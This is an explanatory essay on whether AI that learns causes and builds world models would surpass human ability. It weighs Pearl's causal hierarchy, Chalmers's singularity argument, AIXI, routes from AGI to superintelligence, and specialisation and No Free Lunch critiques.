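# Would an AI that learns causes and builds world models go beyond human ability?

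## What the question means and how the argument runs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work for which people use their minds, such as translating a letter, diagnosing an illness or planning a route. Most current systems are built with machine learning, in which engineers write a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training procedure changes those values until the program does well on examples or in trial runs. People have long disagreed about how capable such systems could become. Some argue that if a machine can learn what causes what and plan with a model of the world, there is no reason its abilities should stop at the human level. They say that with more computing power and experience, it will keep improving and surpass the people who built it.

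Critics object to this claim for several reasons. Some think that capability is specialised, so no single system becomes strong at most things. Others expect a system that learns from human writing and examples to stay close to the people who produced them. Still others doubt that a cleverer learner would learn much more from the world than people already do, because much of the world is chaotic, hidden or slow to respond. Answering one objection may not answer the others, so it helps to divide the argument into separate steps. The terms "cause", "model", "human level" and "tend toward" need defining first, because each has more than one meaning in this debate.

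### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. An old example from philosophy illustrates the difference. A fall in air pressure moves a barometer and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm, but the barometer does not affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits a version of this example to Richard Jeffrey in 1969.

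In an invented example, the pressure is low on 20 of 70 days, and storms follow on 16 of those. There are 5 storms on the other 50 days. That makes 21 storms in 70 days, so with no other information the chance of a storm on a given day is 0.3. The needle follows the pressure exactly, so anyone who sees a low reading should raise the estimate to 16 in 20, or 0.8. This is seeing, written $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) = 0.8$.

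Now somebody forces the needle down with a finger. The air has not changed. The pressure is still low on only 20 days in 70, whatever the dial shows, and the chance of a storm stays where it was:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{reading} = \text{low})) = 0.8 \times \tfrac{20}{70} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{50}{70} = 0.3$$

The *do* marks an intervention, which means setting a variable rather than observing it. We can usually infer something about the cause of a reading, and so about that cause's other effects, but not when someone has set the reading by hand, because that overrides the usual cause.

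Moving the needle counts as an intervention in this sense only if the setting comes from something unconnected with the air pressure, such as a randomising device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure first and then sets the dial to match. Low readings and storms would still coincide, even though a free human choice moved the needle each time. Medical trials assign drugs by lot to avoid the same problem.

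Imagining is about what would have happened. Yesterday the needle was low and a storm came. If someone had held the needle up, the storm would still have come, because the needle has no influence on storms. The probability of a storm in this case is 1, whereas it is 0.3 if someone holds the needle up on a day we know nothing about. The two differ because we know that a storm came yesterday, and we keep that fact fixed while changing the needle's position. Experiments alone do not settle questions of this kind. A drug trial can give the average effect of a treatment, but as Pearl notes, nobody can rerun the trial on the same treated patients to see how they would have done without the drug.

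A learner that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher ones. Suppose a learner has only a log of readings and storms. The log is consistent with pressure driving both, but also with a falling needle causing storms, in which case the forced needle would give 0.8. More days of the same log would not show which explanation is right. This is a problem of *identification*, which is whether the available kind of data could settle a causal question even if the learner had an unlimited amount of it. Ordinary equations don't help either. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl complained that algebra is symmetric and cannot express which of two things causes the other.

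A learner can sometimes predict the effect of an action without taking it. Someone who also logs the air pressure, and who knows that pressure acts on both the needle and the weather, can work out the 0.3 above without touching the dial. Much of Pearl's technical work concerns when such a calculation is possible. So a learner can get past seeing either by acting on the world or by bringing causal knowledge to the data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) matches the levels to kinds of machine learning. It places learning from fixed data at the level of seeing, and the level of doing includes "multi-armed bandits", which are programs that choose repeatedly among options and record the reward from each choice.

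Pearl thought the distinction explained a good deal about people. Natural selection took millions of years to give eagles and snakes their eyesight, while humans built eyeglasses and telescopes in barely a thousand. He attributed this to a mental model of their surroundings that humans could alter at will in imagination. His claim about machines is only that they need such a model to reach human-level ability. Most of the dispute is about whether the model would take them beyond it.

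### World models and planning

A *causal model* describes which variables go together and what would happen if someone set one of them from outside. A *world model* is whatever in a system lets it predict what follows from a state and an action. The term is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and several other things. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly. If the world is in state $s$ and the agent takes action $a$, there is some probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. Under this definition, a world model is an estimate of these probabilities that is off by no more than some error $\epsilon$. A representation of only the current state does not qualify, because it does not predict what an action would lead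 to.

An agent with such a model can calculate what to do. Richens and colleagues use the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a broken machine or find an engineer. Suppose the repair takes three steps and the model assigns each a 0.9 chance of working, while it assigns the search for the engineer a 0.8 chance. The planner multiplies the chances of the steps in each plan, gets 0.73 for the repair, and chooses to find the engineer. The robot then carries out only the first action, moving to the door, and recalculates from its new state. If the door is unexpectedly locked, the chance of reaching the engineer drops and the repair may become the better choice. Zhu describes this cycle of predicting, acting once and replanning as a standard way to keep prediction errors from accumulating.

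A robot can learn by imitating recorded human demonstrations, but Zhu points out that this method has no explicit mechanism for doing better than the demonstrators. By contrast, a planner can evaluate actions that nobody demonstrated, but it gains from this only if its model is accurate for those actions, which are often the ones the training data cover worst.

World models and causal models overlap but are not the same. A weather robot that cannot touch a barometer could predict both its needle and the storm very well from one hour to the next without ever learning whether the needle affects the storm. Richens and colleagues make the general point that a system can know what its own actions lead to without knowing how two things that change together are related. The argument about surpassing humans depends on a system learning both kinds of model.

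### Which humans, and what kind of tendency

Weather forecasting also shows that "human level" can mean very different standards. A typical adult looks at the sky and guesses. A trained forecaster does better, and the best individual forecaster in the country does better still. A national weather service, with satellites, supercomputers and staff who check one another's work, beats all of them. A machine at human level might therefore match typical adults, experts, the best individual or organised groups with tools. The last standard can also change, because a weather service can start using the machine.

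Another yardstick is the best performance that anyone or anything could achieve. The gap between the best human performance and this ideal is *headroom*. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful adult already plays it perfectly. Richens and colleagues score their agents against this kind of ideal. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8 and the actual agent manages 0.72, it falls short by a tenth of 0.8, so its *failure rate* is 0.1. Because this calculation doesn't include human performance, an agent with a very low failure rate can still be at an ordinary human level if the task has little headroom, and one with a mediocre failure rate can be superhuman at a task people do badly.

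Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). This excludes a chess program that no grandmaster can beat, because it excels in only one domain, as well as a system that is only slightly better than people at everything.

The claim that a machine would *tend toward* superintelligence is also ambiguous. It can mean only that superintelligence is possible in principle, in that no law of nature forbids it. It can mean that superintelligence is the default result of more resources, so that developers who keep adding computing power, data, experience and engineering effort will get there unless something stops them. Or it can mean that the change would be rapid, taking months or a few years. Possibility is a weak claim, since many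 possible things are never made. The argument from causes and models is about the default result, which could hold even if reaching superintelligence took fifty years. That argument can't by itself support the much stronger claim that the change would be rapid.

### The four premises

In its fullest form the argument has four premises.

1. Success across many long tasks and under changed conditions requires learning how the world works, causes included.
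2. Such a model serves goals that played no part in the system's training.
3. Nothing ties the model's accuracy or the depth of planning to human limits.
4. Better models and better planning keep paying off above human performance in most domains that matter.

If all four hold, developers who try to make their systems competent at more things also push them toward better models of the world, and with enough resources those systems surpass people in most domains.

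Premise 1 has mathematical support. Richens and colleagues proved a version for agents that reach many multi-step goals, and Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved one for agents that cope with many changed conditions. The second paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor cannot make random decisions just to learn from the results. To judge which patients are most at risk, the doctor must already know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

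The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied this premise in 1991. He proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of sensing and acting with no stored representation. Richens and colleagues grant that systems in this spirit have since handled a wide range of tasks, but reply that such a system may contain a model that nobody deliberately put there. Even if premise 1 is true, training may not supply what success requires. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that can't be identified from its training data, however strongly the training rewards having one. The log of readings and storms is an example of data that leave the causal model unidentified.

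Premise 2 extends the argument from one task to many. Someone who understands how pressure, the barometer's needle and storms are related can use that knowledge to decide when to cut hay, when to keep boats in harbour or whether the barometer needs repair, even though they learned it for none of these purposes. Richens and Everitt proved an idealised version, in which a complete causal model is enough to find the best policy for any objective over the variables it contains, and small errors in the model lead to correspondingly small losses in performance. Critics can object that the result is limited to those variables. A model of the weather, for example, does not help with the price of hay. Critics who think capability comes in specialised forms deny the strong version of premise 2 that the argument needs, in which a single model or a single learner is broad enough to serve most human goals.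 They expect a collection of narrow competences instead.

Premise 3 is that no limit stops AI systems at the human level. Accuracy is measured by the size of the error $\epsilon$, and depth of planning by the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and neither measure is defined in terms of human ability. Memory, attention and a working life of a few decades limit how well anyone can model a river basin, for example, and a computer does not share those particular limits. The opposing view is that human limits carry over through the training data, because a system that learns by reproducing what people wrote and did may repeat their mistakes and stop where their knowledge stopped. This supposed limit is called the *imitation ceiling*, and anyone who believes that it binds AI systems rejects premise 3.

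A machine could satisfy the first three premises and still gain almost nothing over people if most tasks were like noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. Premise 4 rules this out, and people who think the world limits every learner reject it. Richens and colleagues, whose theorem supports premise 1, also list obstacles that support this objection: the openness and unpredictability of real systems, limited data, and confounding, where a hidden common cause is at work, such as air pressure in a log that doesn't record it. If wide competence requires an accurate model, training a widely competent agent is at least as hard as learning that model, and no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long tasks where the dynamics can't be learned.

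That restriction applies to people as much as machines, though, since a human forecaster and a superintelligence would be predicting the same atmosphere. Premise 4 requires the limit to be well above what people have achieved in most of the domains that matter. A theorem that compares agents with the best possible agent doesn't show how far people are from that limit.

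## The case that nothing in the method stops at human level

Premise 3 is that nothing limits the accuracy of a machine's model, or the depth of its planning, to the human level. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave one of the most careful arguments for a claim of this kind. He numbered its steps so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is false.

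### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses three labels. *AI* is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and *AI+* is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. It is his term for superintelligence, and it sets a higher bar than Bostrom's definition does. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
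2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers deliberately kept this definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion would be close to a truism.

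He supports step 1 mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Step 3 relies on machines that design better machines. Step 2 is closest to premise 3, because it takes a system from ordinary human ability to ability beyond that of the best human.

His reason for step 2 is that AI will come from an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to build more intelligent systems. If AI comes from such a method, people will soon be able to extend it, and extending it will produce AI+. Both claims more or less follow from the definition, so the argument depends on whether the method that first produces AI will be extendible. LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, a summary on an AI discussion forum, suggests ordinary programming as a candidate because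 all known software seems improvable.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are hard to extend beyond it. People already create such intelligence by having children, but nobody knows how to improve that process so that it yields geniuses. Simulating a brain has a similar problem, since a faithful copy of an average brain would have average abilities. The New Atlantis reported a talk in which Chalmers said neither method was extendible and named simulated evolution as the most plausible route.

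Learning a world model looks more promising than copying a brain, because developers can improve it in several ways. More data, a larger network or better sensors can reduce the model's error, and more computing power lets the planner look further ahead. Suppose a model predicts each step of a plan correctly with probability 0.99 and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of getting all 50 steps of a plan right is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. If developers cut the error to a tenth, raising the probability for each step to 0.999, the model has the same chance of getting 500 steps right. This arithmetic applies whether the model starts out better or worse than a human expert.

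However, the method has to be easy to improve when it reaches human level, and earlier improvement doesn't guarantee that. A developer who has trained a system on human records may find that the records contain little that the best people don't already know. More data of the wrong kind wouldn't help, just as nobody could work out from a longer log of barometer readings and storms which causes which. Developers can therefore keep improving a world model only as long as they can find data that would correct its remaining errors.

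### The human range on a longer scale

A method that can be extended might still take a very long time to get from average human ability to the best if the gap were large. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that it is small. We usually put a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of a scale because nearly everyone we compare falls between them. If we add a mouse and a chimpanzee, the two humans end up close together. Their brains are much the same size and layout, and both can talk, while the chimpanzee cannot. On this view, there is no reason for the scale to end just beyond Einstein, and a machine that had gone from the mouse's level to the village idiot's would have only a little further to go to pass Einstein.

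Bostrom adds an argument from evolution. Our ancestors gradually became more intelligent, and they started a technological civilisation once they were able to. If a less intelligent species could have started one, it probably would have done so first. Human intelligence is therefore probably near the minimum needed, and natural selection has had little time to raise it in the few hundred generations since farming began. Humans are the first design that worked, and a first design is rarely the best possible. Chalmers likewise thought it unlikely that human processing is even close to the limits of what is physically possible.

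Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports a related point from Yudkowsky about brain size. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the gain in ability between the two species did not need an exponential increase in hardware. But selection can change brain size fairly quickly, so if size had been enough, the change would probably have taken much less time. This suggests that a better design also mattered. That is encouraging about how much computing power the next gain in AI might need, but less encouraging about whether anyone can find the design.

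The long scale has a weakness, which is that it has no units. We can agree that a mouse, a chimpanzee and Einstein come in that order without knowing the distances between them. On an algebra test, the chimpanzee and the mouse both score zero, while the gap between two humans can be enormous. If the test is finding food in a forest, the chimpanzee may beat both humans. The argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes humans are at the top of the scale, but it can't show how much room there is above us.

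### Limits that belong to brains

The table below lists the human limits that come up most often in this argument. The figures for working memory, firing rate and signal speed come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the rest are approximate.

| Limit | In people | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Four or five items at once | Depends on hardware and design |
| Firing or switching rate | About 200 times a second at most | About 2 billion times a second |
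| Signal speed | 120 metres a second at most | Up to 300 million metres a second, the speed of light |
| Size | A brain of about 1.4 litres | A building or several |
| Working life | Forty or fifty years | No fixed end, as a program can move to new hardware |
| Passing on a skill | Years of teaching for each pupil | Copying a file |

Sotala adds that the birth canal limits the size of the skull, that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and that wiring takes up a larger share of a brain as it gains neurons. These constraints have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. Returns to intelligence may well diminish sharply at some point, but it would be a coincidence if that point were exactly at the limit biology sets for humans.

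Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, give a similar list and stress that the machine's advantages grow as computers improve. They also point out that identical copies of a system can share what they learn directly, by averaging the changes training makes to each copy. Human students can't combine what they learn in this way.

These comparisons are easy to overstate. A processor may switch ten million times as fast as a neuron fires, but that does not make it ten million times as intelligent. A person recognises a face in about half a second, which leaves time for only a hundred or so firings in a row, so the brain must get most of its power from billions of neurons working at once. Sotala similarly argues that adding memory chips to a computer that simulated a brain would not enlarge the simulated brain's working memory, which may depend more on how well the brain's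 design separates relevant information from irrelevant.

The limits in the table also hold back individuals much more than organised groups with tools. A national weather service can use computers to handle more than four or five items at a time, and it retains knowledge when a forecaster retires by keeping records and training successors. Genewein and colleagues accept that faster computers help people too, but expect AI systems to gain far more from them.

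### What a machine could do better than an expert

Sotala also asks what human experts are good at, and whether a machine could do the same things better. He divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation, drawing mostly on the psychologist Gary Klein. In one of Klein's cases, a firefighter's crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect, and the room was far too hot and too quiet for a small fire. The firefighter didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed moments later. The main fire had been in a basement he didn't know existed. He had recognised that the scene didn't fit the pattern of a kitchen fire. With more time, he might have worked out where the heat was coming from by mentally simulating how the fire could have started and spread.

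Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causal factors and six changes of state. He describes a professor who predicted Poland's move from socialism to a market economy fairly well using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The professor's main mistake was to believe the government when it said it would be ruthless about closing unproductive factories. Sotala notes that computer models already handle thousands of variables, although combining models of very different kinds would be harder. A machine's simulation could also be explicit, so after a mistake like the professor's, someone could add the government's caution as a fourth factor and run it again. A machine could also follow several lines of research at once, while a person has to put other questions aside to investigate one.

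Sotala argues that machines can find patterns in large collections of data that experts would never notice. He also thinks that much of the feedback they need already exists in records. Chess players, for example, improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it and then checking. People tire and can keep this up only for a while, but a machine with enough computing power could do the same with all the data it receives.

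He uses a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to show that better prediction is possible. Scores ran from 0 (perfect) to 2, and random guessing earned 0.5. In the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, about what someone would score by always giving the correct answer a probability of 81 per cent. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

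This is good evidence that most people are well below the limit of what anyone can predict, but the superforecasters were human too, so it doesn't show that the best people are below it. It is also in some tension with the hope that larger simulations would make a large difference, because Sotala thinks the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. He takes this to mean that considering a few more factors can improve predictions a great deal, but it could equally mean that good predictions depend on choosing the right factors, and extra memory would not provide the judgement to do that.

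Sotala also cites a study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. About 1 per cent of the general population hold a patent, compared with 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter of the study's top 1 per cent in ability, 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter, and 19 per cent of a group selected at the one-in-10,000 level. These figures show no sign that extra ability stops helping near the top of the human range. But the groups may differ in more than ability, since very talented children often get better teaching and more encouragement. Sotala concludes that there is "a reasonable chance" that AI could substantially outperform humans in many domains, which is a much weaker claim than that it would do so by default.

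### A measure with no human mark on it

A more abstract defence of premise 3 begins by defining intelligence without mentioning people. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and argued that most of them come down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

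Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, meaning a world with a rule for giving out rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$, so $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. The agent's intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments in $E$.

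Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 2 and 4 bits. Their weights would be 0.25 and 0.0625, and a perfect agent would score 0.3125. A person who earns 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second scores $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.0625 \times 0.4 = 0.225$. A machine that earns 0.9 in both scores 0.281. Nothing in the formula changes when an agent reaches the person's score.

The same example shows why the measure can mislead. A narrow program that is perfect in the first environment and useless in the second scores 0.25, so it counts as more intelligent than the person. The ranking also depends on the programming language used to measure length. If another language gave the first environment 4 bits and the second 2, the person would score 0.15 and the narrow program only 0.0625. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, so theorists often treat the choice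 as unimportant, but Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice. They also mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong test for systems that have to be useful in ours.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It treats every program that could be generating its observations as a hypothesis, initially gives shorter programs more weight, and rules out programs that new observations contradict. Suppose it has rained for three days, and the only programs that fit are a 5-bit one for "it always rains" and a 9-bit one for "it rains for three days and then stays dry". The shorter program has $2^{4} = 16$ times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives rain on the fourth day a probability of 16 in 17. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of the task, averaged over the remaining programs.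 It sometimes chooses an action mainly to learn from it, if the information is likely to bring more reward later.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, including those that run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can identify all of these. Computable approximations exist, and in principle they improve with more time and computing power. But Genewein and colleagues warn that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. They compare the theory with thermodynamics, which describes engines in general but not how to build a modern one. AIXI has the best average performance over all environments, but a specialised program can beat it on a particular set of tests.

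The existence of AIXI therefore shows that the scale continues to an ideal far above human performance. It is much less informative about the agents that people can build in practice. Human intelligence could be far below AIXI and still close to the best that any practical machine could manage. The formula gives no reason to expect this, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Routes past human level

Legg and Hutter helped write *From AGI to ASI*, which uses their measure as its framework. The paper describes how development might continue after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed large groups of experts in virtually every domain, which is a more demanding standard than Bostrom's. As a rough guide, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated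 experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, and developers could follow several at once:

- **More computing power, data and larger models.** The paper estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Multiplied together, these make about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion.
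- **New methods.** Some would extend current practice, for example by letting a system go on learning after its release or by giving it an explicit world model. Others would replace current practice altogether, and nobody can forecast those.
- **Groups of AI systems.** Many systems at human level might together achieve what none could alone, as the staff of a research institute do. It isn't clear how much a group would gain if all its members were copies of one model, since human groups benefit from the differences between their members.
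- **AI that improves AI,** which could speed up the other three.

They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives". They regard it as hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems would amount to ASI, even if no single one of them was better than a person. Chalmers would not count greater speed as greater intelligence, so by his standard a person's mind running a thousand times faster is still not AI+. A reader can therefore accept the argument from groups, and with it superintelligence in the first sense, without accepting premise 3, which says that a system's model and planning can themselves become better than ours.

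The paper connects present methods to AIXI to argue that a single system could go further. Training a large network to predict text from across the internet can be seen as a limited version of AIXI's universal prediction, and developers could add planning to it. The authors call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and one of them, Alexander Lerchner, suspects that systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. The authors think it very unlikely that a modern system trained on just as much text, but limited to science from before Newton, would arrive at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, a single system might stop near human level while groups of systems went further. But no one has reported running the pre-Newton test, and a system that could also carry out experiments would be in a different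 position from one that could only read.

### From no barrier to a tendency

Even if we accept all of this, the absence of a known barrier shows only that a machine could pass human level, not that one will by default. Similarly, no law of physics keeps airliners below the speed of sound, and Concorde carried passengers at twice that speed from 1976 to 2003. Yet airliners today fly at about the same speed as those of the 1960s, because flying faster costs more than most passengers will pay.

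AI developers have a stronger incentive than airlines did, since a more capable system can do work that people now pay other people to do. That makes continued effort likely, but effort produces steady progress only if developers can keep meeting the demands of each new gain. Suppose that every equal step in ability needed ten times as much effective computing power as the one before. At the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers would take one step a year until that growth slowed, and then their progress would slow too. Whether they reached human level before then would depend on the number of steps required, which neither the long scale nor the formula for intelligence gives.

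Chalmers's condition about defeaters leaves open whether AI would stall near human level. In a footnote, he allows that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the capacity to build the better system. If it counts as a defeater, his argument could be sound even if AI stalled near human level because the next step required too many resources. If it doesn't, anyone who claims that the method is extendible has to show that there would still be enough resources to improve it at that level.

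## The case that capability comes in specialised forms

Even if developers had the resources to keep improving a system past human level, it might pass that level at only one kind of task. Premise 2 would rule this out, because it says that a good model of the world also helps with goals that played no part in the system's training. Critics of premise 2 think ability is narrower than this, and that becoming excellent at one thing makes a system worse at others.

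In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues argue that capability comes in specialised forms. One of those colleagues is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. They expect machines to pass human level and want AI that exceeds people at any task people can do. They recommend world models as a way to get there. But they reject the idea that a single general mind would do all this, and they don't think the word "general" fits any mind, including ours.

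### Whether people are general

People usually call human intelligence general for one of two reasons. The first is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as plan a journey, walk over rough ground and reason about shapes. The second is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then use humans as the model of it.

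Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He represents the furthest that humans have adapted to chess, yet writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun has attributed people's weakness at chess to the brain's small memory and slow search. If a player has about 30 possible moves each turn, the next four moves could go 810,000 ways, which is more than anyone can hold in mind. By contrast, robots still struggle with physical skills that any cat has. Moravec's paradox is the name for this pattern, in which computers do well at tasks that people find hard but badly at tasks that people find easy. Goldfeder and colleagues explain it by evolution, which honed the skills our ancestors needed to survive rather than skills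 like chess.

LeCun had made the same argument on a podcast in December 2025, where he called human generality an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Elon Musk then posted "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

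Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence measures success across every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis meant something weaker by general intelligence, the capacity to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximations of Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation a real computer can. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree.

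Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, our time, memory and attention are finite, so we can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. They write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots". They are right that time limits us. With enough paper and patience, Carlsen could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and play its moves. But if a move took a billion steps and he did one a second, he would need about 32 years to make it.

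The point about the share of possible problems is weaker. Suppose a problem consists of sorting objects into two groups by ten yes/no features. There are 1,024 possible objects and $2^{1024}$ ways to sort them, a number with 309 digits. No person or machine could learn more than a minute fraction of these. But nearly all of them are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn, so being unable to learn them is hardly a limitation. Premise 2 concerns the problems people care about, and a mind could handle a very wide range of those while handling almost none of the logically possible ones.

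François Chollet, creator of the software library Keras, gave a different reason for doubting general intelligence in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and needs them to start controlling the body. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, reproduces Chollet's own summary, in which intelligence is "situational" and the brain is one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. In a 2019 paper, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, allowing for its initial knowledge and amount of experience. Intelligence is therefore always relative to a range of tasks under this definition, and he called human intelligence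 general only in a limited sense.

The best reply to Chollet comes from Hassabis, who pointed out that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess, modern science and the Boeing 747. A mind can therefore start with assumptions suited to one way of life and still be useful far outside it. Chollet could answer that these inventions depended heavily on culture, since aircraft engineers relied on centuries of records and instruments. That is true, but a machine can use records and instruments too.

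Evidence that people are specialised weakens the idea of a general mind, but it also supports premise 4. If the best human is poor at chess by any objective standard, then there is a lot of room to play it better. The more tasks there are like this, the more ways a machine could surpass us.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds, found them all bad, and must now guess whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible answers. The table gives the number of correct guesses, out of two, for three rules the learner might follow.

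| True answer | Guess both bad | Guess both tasty | Guess first bad, second tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| First bad, second tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First tasty, second bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining rule, "first tasty, second bad", also averages 1. So if all four answers are equally likely, every rule is right half the time. A learner who expects the pattern of the first six bowls to continue does no better than one who expects the opposite. The theorem extends this result to larger problems.

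The outcome depends on treating the four answers as equally likely. Suppose instead that bad bowls tend to go together, so that "both bad" has a probability of 0.7 and each of the other answers has 0.1. The rule "guess both bad" now gets this share of its guesses right:

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.8$$

"Guess both tasty" gets 0.2, and the two mixed rules get 0.5. Extrapolation now helps because the learner can use the six bowls already tried to predict the remaining ones, which was impossible when the answers were equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption.

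Wolpert (2020) had already made clear in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he uses the uniform average to compare methods, not to describe the world. He also warns that unequal probabilities don't by themselves favour any particular method. In the oatmeal example, if "both bad" and "both tasty" each have a probability of one half, the probabilities are no longer uniform, but every rule is still right half the time. If "both tasty" has the 0.7, the learner who extrapolates gets only 0.2. A learner succeeds when its assumptions match the problems it meets, and the mathematics alone can't guarantee that match.

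Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a weaker result still holds without the uniform average. Any method that draws conclusions from data by a fixed rule will do badly in some situation where another such method does well. This rules out a learner that is best at everything, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right to use it against definitions of AI that cover every computable task.

The theorem weakens premise 2 much less, because that premise requires one system to serve most human goals in the world we live in. A commenter in a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, argued that a superintelligent machine would have to outperform humans "in this universe", and that its helplessness in a random one would be irrelevant. The theorem also applies to people, so if it prevented broad competence, it would prevent ours as well.

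The argument then depends on whether the problems people care about have enough in common for one learner to suit most of them. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say the world is plainly full of structure that a learner can exploit. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested a more precise version of this claim. They measured simplicity as Legg and Hutter's formula does, by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data can hardly ever be compressed, but they were able to greatly compress the labels of many real datasets.

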